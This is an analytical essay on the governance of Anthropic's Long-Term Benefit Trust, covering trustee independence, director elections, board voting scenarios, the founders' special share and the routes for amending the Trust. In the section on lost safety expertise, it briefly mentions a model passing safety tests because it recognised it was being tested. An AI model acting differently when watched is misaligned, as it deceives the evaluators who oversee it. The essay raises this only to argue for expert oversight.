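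An Anthropic spokesperson explained the choice of Tino Cuéllar as global affairs chief by citing his ability to build consensus, long experience of government and expertise in AI, according to a Reuters report that La República published in Spanish as *Anthropic nombra director de asuntos globales para abordar política sobre IA* (2026). *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) discussed the hiring in the context of the company's Pentagon blacklisting and its fights over export controls. By September, *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts* (Pho, 2026) was calling him the company's "global face".

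Public criticism of the move on governance grounds is hard to find. Dastin and Constantin both wrote about it mainly as a step in Anthropic's dealings with the Trump administration. Yet it is the most awkward episode in the Trust's history as far as independence is concerned, because a trustee responsible for choosing directors to oversee management joined management.

Anthropic's published descriptions of the rules did not forbid Cuéllar's move from the trust to the company. They require trustees to be independent while they serve, and Cuéllar gave up the seat. The descriptions mention no waiting period before a trustee can work for the company, and no duty to report job talks or to step back from decisions during them. The trust agreement may contain such terms, in which case it would matter whether Anthropic and Cuéllar followed them.

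A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic after leaving the Trust has a reason to please its executives while still serving, and the reward can be far bigger than a trustee's fee. The shares that Anthropic's chief financial officer sold in November 2026 were worth about $69 million at the offering price. The rule on financial interests doesn't prevent this, because a trustee can own nothing in Anthropic and still hope for a job there that pays in stock. The remaining trustees have now seen that a seat on the Trust can lead to a senior job, and future candidates will know it too.

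None of this is evidence that Cuéllar favoured the company as a trustee. To judge that, an outsider would need to know when his job talks with Anthropic began and what the Trust decided after that. For example, the trustees elected Bernanke during Cuéllar's last weeks or months on the Trust. Cuéllar should have left that choice to the others if he was already discussing a job, but he had no such reason to recuse himself if Anthropic first approached him in late July.

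In the move's favor, Cuéllar took the job openly, and a manager who has sat on the Trust may explain its concerns to colleagues better than an outsider could. A permanent ban on later employment would deter some good candidates, especially those in the middle of their careers. A waiting period of a year or two would deter far fewer and still remove most of the temptation, since few companies hold a senior job open that long. US law already requires federal officials negotiating for a job with a company to keep out of government matters that affect its finances. The trustees could adopt the same rule with almost no downside.

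Matheny left within months of the Trust's launch to prevent conflicts that might arise from his employer's policy work, before anyone had pointed to an actual conflict. By that standard, a trustee in talks about an executive post at Anthropic would leave or step aside as soon as the talks began.

### The loss of AI safety specialists

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes trustees with "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The company listed the same four fields in 2023, when the description was accurate. Christiano had helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and his research centre ran early tests of whether models could do dangerous things on their own. Matheny had spent much of his career in and around government working on the risks of advanced technologies. Both had left by April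 2024, and no trustee elected since has come from AI safety research.

Anthropic reflected this in its July 2026 summary, writing that the trustees' collective experience "spans global health, national security, law, policy, and economics". AI safety isn't on that list, although it came first in the registration statement three months later. Cuéllar, who had at least helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models, then left.

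Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap. He advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI, uses AI tools in his research and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce results when models answer the same question differently. He knows how AI behaves in use, and as a physicist he can follow a technical argument, but that is different from having studied how a model might deceive its testers. He also had a connection to Anthropic before his appointment, having helped the faculty get access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He gave up the advisory post less than three weeks before joining the Trust but stayed on the faculty's generative AI committee. If that committee influences which models Harvard pays for, he should keep out of its decisions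 about Anthropic.

Mowshowitz's doubt about the Trust as an AI safety body matters in practice. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give trustees reports on a new model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. Someone has to notice if the tests were too easy, or if the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. A trustee without a background in AI safety will probably have to take the staff's word on this. Choosing directors raises the same problem, because it takes some knowledge of AI safety to tell whether a candidate understands it.

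Anthropic defends the breadth of trustees' backgrounds by arguing that powerful AI will affect far more than technology. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the Trust needed people who understood how AI was "reshaping economies, security, and the balance of power between nations". An economist may well see a threat to workers that a machine learning researcher would miss. Trustees elect directors and give advice rather than test models, so experience of running institutions and dismissing executives could be more useful than technical skill. When they need a specialist, they can ask the company for resources under the contract that Morley and colleagues described.

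Specialists are also hard to keep independent. Many of the best-informed people work or have worked for Anthropic or its rivals, or own shares in them. The others are in demand at organizations that deal with AI companies, and Christiano left the Trust for such a job in government. Economists and global health experts have fewer of these ties.

These are good arguments for having Bernanke and Fontaine on the Trust, but weak ones for having no safety researcher. Hired experts are only a partial substitute. When they disagree with the company's scientists, the trustees must decide whom to believe, which would be much easier with one colleague who knew the field. The Trust has five seats and has not filled them all since 2023, so the trustees could have elected a specialist without giving up anyone's expertise. The obvious candidates are university researchers and people who have tested models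 for governments, since many of them hold no stake in any AI company.

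## The power to elect directors and how it has been used

Trustees most need good judgment when they choose directors, because this is the only major company matter on which they have the final say. Their single Class T share lets them elect and dismiss four of Anthropic's seven directors. They gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, but the directors they chose did not make up a majority of the board until April 2026. One of the four resigned 38 days later.

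### From one seat in five to four in seven

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, the company's board had five seats and the trustees could fill one. Morley and colleagues wrote that this number would rise to two and then three, with each increase coming after a set time or a fundraising milestone. Neither they nor the company published the dates or the sums, but Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board "within 4 years" in any event. Anthropic started gradually because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and suspected that young companies often work best when few people have a say in running them.

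The Trust gained this power well before that deadline. In mid-2024 AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, got a copy of the charter from the State of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars by then, so the funding milestones had probably brought the dates forward.

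The board has since grown to seven seats. By loops's count in October 2026, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock elected one, the investor Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had the other four seats. The listing changed who fills the first three seats but not the number that go to the Trust. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the Trust has four of the seven seats and the founders' company has the other three. Kahn wrote in October 2026 that the Trust would "eventually" elect a majority, but it had already had the right to do so for almost two years.

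The Class T directors, whom the trustees choose, have a majority of one whether they hold three of five seats or four of seven. If one of them leaves or sides with management, the rest can no longer outvote the other directors.

### Slow appointments

The table pairs each seat with the next director to arrive.

| Seat | When the right to fill it began | Director | Appointment announced | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
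| First | September 2023, under the original plan | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, former White House official and Microsoft finance chief | February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | When the board grew; date not public | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | Unknown |
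| Kreps's seat, after he resigned | 22 May 2026 | No announcement by 10 November 2026 | – | More than 5 months |

Anthropic did not say in its notice about Liddell who had chosen him, but loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had. Anthropic's statement in its notice about Narasimhan that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board" supports this. A majority of the seven-member board requires at least four directors, and Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are the obvious four.

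The long wait for that majority is odd. Under the 2024 charter, stockholders other than the Trust were to fill only two of the five seats from November of that year. Yet Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi all stayed on the board, and Anthropic never announced that the trustees had elected any of them. Unless the company had already changed the charter, one of the three held a seat that the Trust had the right to fill. It seems more likely that the trustees left that director in place until a bigger board had enough seats for everyone than that they quietly elected one of the three. If they had, they would have had their majority in May 2025, when Hastings joined, and Anthropic would have had no reason to write "now" eleven months later.

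That would have been considerate to a founder, but it would also mean that the trustees chose for 17 months not to use their most important power.

Critics complained early on that the Trust was slow to elect directors. AI Lab Watch listed the eight-month wait for Kreps among its main concerns and asked how the trustees had selected him. A follow-up comment on the LessWrong version of the post, also titled *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, added that the Trust had not elected anyone to replace Luke Muehlhauser, a director who had left. In October 2026, loops made the same complaint about Kreps's seat, which had been empty for more than four months by then. Loops presumes that Kreps resigned because of a conflict of interest, in which case the trustees may have had little warning.

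Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaint directly. Its best defence is that it promised a majority by 2027 and reached that goal more than a year early. The Trust's defenders also describe it as a backstop, meant to keep the company to its mission over the long run and not to manage it day to day. On that view, a few months without a director might not seem to matter much.

The first defence is fair to the company, which kept its public promise, but it doesn't explain why the trustees waited when the charter already let them act. The second is weaker, because a backstop has to be in place before anyone needs it, and on this record the trustees take most of a year to elect a director. For much of the period, three trustees were also doing the work of five, which may be the real reason for the delay but is hardly reassuring.

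### Electing directors without commanding them

Delaware law makes a corporation's board responsible for managing it. Directors owe the corporation a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own and those of whoever elected them. At a public benefit corporation, they must also balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. A director who simply voted as the trustees instructed would neglect these duties, even if the instruction was wise.

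The trustees can't dictate the company's decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Anthropic likewise said in 2023 that it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". In January 2026 Anthropic described the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders.

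Suppose the trustees believe that a new model needs three more months of testing. They can explain their reasons to the four Class T directors and the chief executive, and ask for the test results. If the directors listen carefully and still think the model is ready, the trustees' only remaining formal step is to remove some of them and elect people who are more likely to agree, though the new directors would also have to make up their own minds.

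Most of the trustees' influence therefore comes from choosing directors. They can ask candidates how they would weigh a dangerous but profitable product and choose those whose answers they trust, but they cannot dictate what directors decide once elected. This is why it matters that no current trustee comes from AI safety research.

### The power to remove a director

The power to remove directors gives the trustees some influence over them after the election. By default, Delaware law lets the holder of a class of stock that elects directors remove those directors without giving a reason. Anthropic writes in the registration statement that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". The word "generally" suggests there are exceptions, which would be in the charter.

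Nothing public suggests that the trustees have ever used their power to remove directors. They may not need to, since a director who wants to stay will hesitate to ignore them. But the threat is less convincing than it looks, because removing directors without replacements ready would leave fewer trustee-elected directors on the board. If the trustees removed two of the four they elected, the other three directors would outnumber the remaining two. At the pace of past appointments, the imbalance could last for months.

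Removing directors could also become harder in the distant future. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to the Reuters article on KSL. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board of this kind only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. It is therefore worth checking whether the listing charter lets the trustees remove Class T directors without cause after the change. If it doesn't, a director could ignore the trustees for up to three years, at a time when the founders' votes no longer matter.

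### Advance notice of major actions

The Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions, which Morley and colleagues describe as key actions by the board that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. loops gives two examples from the September 2026 charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. AI Lab Watch found that the 2024 version gave the Trust five calendar days to respond before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total votes.

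Five days' notice is enough for four or five trustees to meet and speak to the directors, but hardly enough to find, vet and elect a new director. So the notice is most useful when the Trust has already filled all its board seats, or when the trustees keep a candidate in reserve.

The 50% threshold for notice is high. Anthropic could have sold 40% of the votes to one buyer without reaching it. AI Lab Watch would have preferred 2%, though it admitted it didn't know what drawbacks that would have for the company. Since the listing, the founders' share has carried 50.1% of the general vote, leaving 49.9% for all other voting stock combined. If the clause survived unchanged, no sale of ordinary shares could reach 50%, so in practice only a deal that included the founders' share would require notice.

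The trigger for models probably matters more to the Trust's purpose. Whoever holds a copy of a powerful model can use it without Anthropic's safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back. The notice right means trustees don't have to rely on managers to choose to tell them about a transfer. What the right covers depends on how the charter defines a transfer and a capable enough model.

Bilanz describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Neither the lawyers' account nor loops's reading of the charter includes a general veto. The trustees receive notice and can then try to persuade the directors. Four Class T directors voting together could block a proposal, but the decision would belong to those directors, not the trustees.

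### A board split three to three

Kreps's resignation shows how much can depend on one seat. In early October 2026 the board had six members. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan owed their seats to the Trust, while Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi owed theirs to other stockholders. Under the September charter, a chief executive who was also a director could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei held both positions, so he in effect had a second vote in ties where he had no conflict.

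In the table's hypothetical cases, management asks the board to loosen a safety rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and every Class T director present opposes the change unless noted otherwise.

| Situation | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven seats filled | 3 | 4 | The rule stays |
| One Trust seat empty, chief executive breaks the tie | 3 | 3 | The rule changes |
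| One Trust seat empty, no tie-break | 3 | 3 | The rule stays, because a tie defeats a proposal |
| One Trust seat empty, Razavi votes with the Class T directors | 2 | 4 | The rule stays |
| All seven seats filled, one Class T director backs management | 4 | 3 | The rule changes |

The tie-break helps only the side that the chief executive is on. If the Class T directors had instead proposed to tighten the rule, a three–three vote would have defeated them with or without the tie-break. With one seat empty, they lacked the fourth vote they needed to pass their own proposals, and because of the tie-break they could not block one they opposed.

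If the board were voting on Dario Amodei's own dismissal, his conflict of interest would deny him a casting vote. If he also stayed out of the main vote, the three Class T directors could outvote the remaining two. Daniela Amodei might have to stay out as well, since the vote would concern her brother. In October 2026, the directors chosen by the trustees could therefore probably have dismissed the chief executive but not stopped him from loosening a safety rule.

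This assumes that directors vote in blocs according to who elected them, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic's directors have ever done so. Razavi, an investor, might well be more cautious than the founders about some risks and less cautious about others. The trustees could also have ended the problem at any time by electing a seventh director.

It is not clear that the trustees have filled the seat. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows no new director between the filing of 26 October and 10 November 2026, and press coverage of the filing mentions only the three Class T directors already in office. The seat was therefore probably still empty when the company's shares began trading on 19 November. The final prospectus would settle this, because a company has to list its directors there. The registration statement says that Class T directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized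 members" of the board, which is consistent with a vacancy because "authorized members" refers to seats, whether or not they are filled.

The tie-break is just as uncertain. Loops described the September charter, which the listing charter has almost certainly replaced, and neither the cover of the registration statement nor the Reuters article mentions a casting vote. The answer is in the listing charter or, failing that, the new bylaws. If the tie-break has survived, an empty Trust seat does more harm now than it did in October, because the founders' company now controls the election of all three directors on the other side. In October, outside investors had elected one of the three.

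### "Controlled company" status

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and board nominations to them. It makes an exception for a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic's registration statement describes the company as controlled, and the Reuters article attributes this status to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exception to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating and corporate governance committee.

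The exception makes most sense for a company with a dominant owner, such as a founding family or a parent corporation, which can protect its own money from management without the help of independent directors. The trustees have no money in Anthropic and may know less about the company than any of its executives, so they need independent directors more than a controlling family would. Yet because Anthropic gave the trustees control of most board seats, it may now place one of its top managers on a committee that other listed companies reserve for outsiders.

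The effect on the Trust's seats may be small. The trustees elect the Class T directors regardless of the committee's views, and Nasdaq's rules on nominations don't apply to seats that a third party has the legal right to fill. But committees of this kind often also handle directors' conflicts of interest, review the board's performance and recommend who should sit on its other committees. If Anthropic's committee makes these recommendations, the president has a say in who serves on the board's safety and risk committee, which may have to question her decisions. The committee's charter, which listed companies usually publish, should show what its duties are.

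The exception is optional, so Anthropic could have kept the committee fully independent. It doesn't apply to the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and must still consist of independent directors.

For now, the trustees' choices hold the board's main oversight posts. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that at most companies includes running the meetings that executives don't attend. But neither member of the safety committee has a background in AI safety. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, which is probably good preparation for deciding whether the evidence supports releasing a product. He will still have to rely on others to judge whether a test of a model measured what it was supposed to.

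### Whether the Trust has changed a decision

There is no public evidence that the Trust has ever changed a decision or plan of Anthropic's management. The trustees have elected directors, given advice, commented on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and received reports on new models, but no published account of this work describes the company dropping or altering a plan because they objected.

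The closest candidate is a release that Anthropic delayed. Vonk reports that the founders, in their letter to investors, reserve the right to move more slowly for safety and cite a model that the company at first held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. The Trust exists to encourage this kind of decision, but the founders offer it as proof of their own restraint, and Vonk's account of the letter describes no role for the trustees. If the founders would have held the model back without the Trust, the delay is evidence of their judgment rather than the Trust's power.

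The Trust certainly made these appointments. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders don't like, and that objection still holds after four appointments. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held top jobs at large companies, and investors might easily have picked them too. When Narasimhan joined, Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, praised him for "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly", and Daniela Amodei was grateful to have him. Anthropic's announcements don't show whether the trustees and executives simply agreed on good candidates or the executives suggested the names and the trustees went along.

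This silence does not prove that the Trust is powerless. Board discussions are confidential, and managers may never propose a plan they expect directors to reject, so the Trust could be an effective check without any public evidence of it. The Trust's directors have also had little chance to win a contested vote. They are known to have held a majority of the sitting board only for the 38 days from 14 April to 22 May 2026. Before then the trustees had not filled enough seats, and afterwards the Trust's directors were one short of a majority.

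Still, a Trust that never objected to anything would have produced the same public record. Stronger evidence of independence would be a director whom the trustees removed, a candidate they elected against the executives' wishes, or a published case in which their advice changed a release. The choice of Kreps's successor could provide such evidence. That director's vote will decide whether the Class T directors can outvote the rest of the board, so it will matter whether the trustees pick another executive whom management would have been happy to pick itself.

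## The founders' special share and the other classes of stock

The Trust votes only on its own directors. All other stockholder decisions, including the other three board seats and mergers, go to a general vote. Since the listing, seven co-founders have held a majority of that vote through a single share. They include the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to oversee.

### Five classes of stock

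| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote; none on Class T directors | None |
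| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors; no general vote | None |

Only Class A carries both general votes and a claim on profits, and it is the only class on sale to the public. Its holders can't win a simple-majority vote that the founders oppose. Anthropic fixed the founders' share of the vote at 50.1%, so selling more Class A stock spreads the other 49.9% among more people without reducing the founders' majority.

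### How the founders' share works

Founder LLC has seven members: Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann isn't among them, although Anthropic's prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder".

Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes and owned too little stock to control the company without them. Dario Amodei held about 2%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the new share was modeled on the special class of stock that keeps the founders of Palantir, a data analysis company, in control.

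Founder LLC casts its 50.1% as a block, and a majority of its members decides how. Any four of the seven can therefore decide a general vote. If no majority agrees, the LLC's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A stockholders. When all seven members vote yes or no, one side always has at least four votes, so this rule matters only when someone abstains, when there are more than two options, or after a founder has left.

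Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three on a stockholder proposal, and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour. The founders' 50.1% would divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, with about 30.1 points for the proposal and 20 against. The combined vote would be 60% in favour, so the Class A stockholders would decide the result. The founders would still have some influence, because they each own about 240 million Class A shares.

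The founders can give away most of their shares without losing control. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock and, by Lichtenberg's account, could donate 98% and keep a say over the special share. If all seven donated 98%, they would together hold about 34 million shares, roughly 0.2% of the company, and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

The share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders lose their place if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report on a draft of the registration statement. Control could narrow even further if only three founders were left, because two would be a majority.

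The same Reuters report describes the limit as two or fewer "co-founders or their successors", while Lichtenberg counts only the seven founders. If successors count, the founders could choose people to take their places and the share might last for decades. Readers can check the founder agreement, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 99.2, for who can become a successor and who decides what "cause" means.

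### Three-year board terms after the founders

When the founders' share ends, Class A stockholders will have the whole general vote and can therefore fill the three seats the founders now control. Anthropic will then switch to staggered three-year terms. With seven seats, the board will have groups of two, two and three directors, and only one group will face election each year.

A staggered board slows a hostile takeover. At a company that elects every director annually, someone who buys enough votes can replace the whole board at one meeting. With staggered terms, the buyer must win at two annual meetings to get a majority, which gives the existing directors a year in between to find a way to stop the takeover. A Reuters article carried by KSL connects Anthropic's choice of a staggered board with the company's long-standing worry that AI could fall into authoritarian or nefarious hands.

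As long as the Trust keeps its seats, staggered terms add only a little to this protection, because a buyer with every Class A share could fill at most three of the seven seats, however often they came up. The terms would matter far more if the Trust also lost its Class T stock. Anthropic has planned for that too. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

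Large American companies have mostly given up staggered boards, because directors who face election every year respond faster to stockholders' complaints about pay or strategy. Anthropic wants less of that pressure, so a poor director in one of the general seats could stay for up to three years after investors had lost confidence in them.

### What employees vote on

The charter has to list the matters on which Class E can vote, but on the cover of its registration statement Anthropic describes them only as "certain limited matters". Popular AI calls them "specified protections", and Business Standard had earlier passed on a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

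At least one of the matters probably concerns the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders can overrule the trustees "with the employees". The founders already have a majority of the general vote, so they would need the employees only for a decision that requires more than a simple majority or a separate vote of the employees' class. Anthropic seems to have created Class E for this purpose, though employees' ordinary Class A shares could also count towards a larger majority.

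Requiring employees' agreement gives the trustees some protection, because the founders would have to persuade thousands of people who know the company from inside. Engineers who thought the trustees were right about a dangerous model could refuse.

But employees aren't neutral between the trustees and the founders. They work for the founders, and many own shares that would gain from a faster release. Employees also lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo, so critics who leave for another AI company lose their vote. In the best-known precedent, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then left. One case at another company is thin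 evidence, but it shows that a workforce can side with a popular chief executive against the people who oversee the company.

### Why Amazon and Google can't outvote the trustees

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, nearly three times as much as the seven founders. Their stock is Class N, which doesn't count in a general vote, so they can't overrule the trustees unless the trust agreement gives them a separate say.

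The exception for votes "required by law" is narrow. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm the rights of that class in particular. Amazon and Google could therefore help block an amendment that stripped Class N of its claim on profits, but they normally wouldn't get a vote on an amendment that affected only the Trust's share.

Amazon and Google can't easily turn their stock into votes. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets the votes. Even if both companies sold all their shares, the buyers would only share the 49.9% of the votes that belongs to Class A.

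Investors and suppliers influence Anthropic mainly through contracts. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If directors held back a model for safety reasons and revenue fell short, Anthropic could lose money it had counted on to pay for computing. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts also govern what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, but adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Trustees can't remove this influence by voting, and the directors they elect would feel it as much as the rest of the board.

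### The case for founder control

Anthropic justifies the special share by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, in both the short and long term. On this view, the founders and trustees are on the same side, and the danger comes from stockholders who want faster growth.

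The founders want to avoid a sale like Twitter's to Elon Musk in 2022. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh other things besides price. The founders' share adds a second barrier, because a bidder who bought all of Anthropic's Class A stock would still have a minority of the general vote.

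The founders can also point to things they have given up. They limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic says it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could put its computing power into research and safety. The limited release is the better example, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and a company short of computing capacity might well skip video for commercial reasons.

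Founder control is also common, though Anthropic's version spreads it among seven people instead of giving it to one. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures should reassure investors who worry about founders with extra votes, but they don't show whether founders keep a promise to put safety ahead of returns, which is what the Trust is for.

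### The people under oversight as the largest voting bloc

Founder LLC's members include the company's chief executive, president and chief compute officer. Critics of the share point out that the trustees' job is to choose directors who will question these executives, who now fill the other three board seats themselves.

The founders may also influence one of the four board seats the trustees help fill. According to Ortutay, the Trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Zinner also reports that one of the Trust's seats requires further approval. This may be why Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors.

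If Ortutay's account is right, the trustees and the founders can each be sure of three directors, and the director with the deciding vote has to be acceptable to both. The trustees need not nominate anyone they distrust, but the founders' committee can reject a nominee it finds too hostile. A candidate both sides accept may be fair, but is unlikely to be the one most willing to confront the chief executive. The trustees would also need the committee's consent to remove that director later.

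Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee therefore matters more than it would at most companies. Zinner reports that the trustees must also give that committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee. So Amodei, as president, can learn who may join the body that oversees her before the appointment takes effect. The committee's exact membership still needs checking, as does whether a majority of the board can change it. If the Class T directors could replace the committee's members by an ordinary board vote, the consent rule would be much weaker than it appears.

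Dismissing a founder might not end that person's influence. Reuters's list of ways to lose a place in Founder LLC doesn't include dismissal without cause. If the board removed a chief executive over a disagreement about safety, that person could stay in the group that elects three of the board's seven members, though the founder agreement might treat such a dismissal differently.

Outside scholars are cautious about how far the Trust can hold the company to its mission. Gadinis thinks it can do so only up to a point, since trustees who disagree with their directors must go to the trouble of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. She also describes a Silicon Valley bubble in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and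 may not ask the right questions about it. Her point counts against relying on even honest stewards. Founders who had talked themselves into releasing a dangerous model would use their votes in good faith, and the special share would protect that mistake from investors as well as it protects their good decisions.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights, discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The special share prevents investors from voting down such a commitment, but it doesn't prevent the founders from changing their own minds. The founders also still have money at stake. After donating 80% of their stock, each would own about 48 million shares, worth some $4.3 billion at the closing price on 20 November 2026, whereas trustees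 are not allowed to own any.

Both accounts of the share are accurate, but the critics' account matters more for judging the trustees' independence. An ordinary stockholder vote already couldn't override the Trust, so the added protection from investors did little for it, while the executives it oversees gained a majority they had never had. Anthropic could have protected itself from investors just as well by giving the 50.1% to the Trust. There are reasonable arguments against that, since trustees serve part-time, know less about the technology and would have had almost complete control of the company. But the founders' knowledge is a better argument for letting them run Anthropic than for letting them help choose the director who could outvote them.

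## Whether stockholders can amend or end the Trust without the trustees

Stockholders can almost certainly overrule the trustees, but the listing seems to have changed which ones can. In 2023 the Trust's designers gave this power to a large supermajority of stockholders, mainly to protect investors. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that the founders now hold it "with the employees".

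### The routes now in force

The exact threshold is in the trust agreement (Exhibit 99.1) and the listing charter. The percentages commentators usually quote, 75% and 85%, come from a charter that Anthropic has since replaced.

| Route | Who must agree | Threshold | Basis and status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overruling the trustees | Founders and employees together | Set in the trust agreement | Mowshowitz, on the registration statement |
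| A change the trustees accept | Trustees and stockholders | No figure in the 2023 account | Morley and colleagues; probably still in force |
| A change the board accepts | Trustees and directors | No figure in the 2023 account | Morley and colleagues; should have ended in November 2024 |
| Converting Class T stock into ordinary stock | The Trust and several other classes | A supermajority of the other classes | loops, on the September 2026 charter; may have changed since |
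| Cutting Class T's powers by amending the charter | The board, the general vote and the Trust | A majority of each, unless the charter sets a higher bar | Delaware's default rules |

Amazon's and Google's non-voting Class N shares should not count towards an override, and neither should the Class T share. The most important term to check is whether the founders' Class F share counts, and for how much.

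Mowshowitz's one-line summary could describe two very different rules. The agreement might require such a large share of all votes that the founders would need employees' Class A shares to reach it. Or it might require separate majorities of the founders' share and the employees' Class E stock. The second rule would be far easier to meet, because four of the seven founders and just over half of the employees' votes would be enough, and outside investors would have no part in it. Separate votes seem more likely, since Anthropic created Class E to vote only on a few specified matters.

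### The designers' case for a failsafe

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust. A supermajority of stockholders could do it alone, over the trustees' objections. The trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. These rules also covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company, so nobody could weaken the Trust by amending whichever was easiest to change.

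The time limit on the directors' route made sense. Once the trustees could choose most of the directors, they and their own appointees could have agreed to enlarge the trustees' powers without asking the stockholders, whose money was at stake.

The designers called the stockholders' route "a kind of failsafe". Trustees choose their own successors, and nobody had tried this structure before, so somebody outside the group needed a way to stop trustees who became reckless or had poor judgment. A court can remove a trustee for breach of trust, but honest bad judgment usually isn't a breach, and a lawsuit may take longer than the company can wait.

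The required supermajority was to grow over time. It made sense to keep changes fairly easy in the first few years, when mistakes in the design were most likely to show up and Anthropic's models were less dangerous. Later, with more experience and more powerful models, the designers wanted the company's commitment to put safety ahead of returns to be harder to undo, since that commitment matters most when breaking it would be most profitable.

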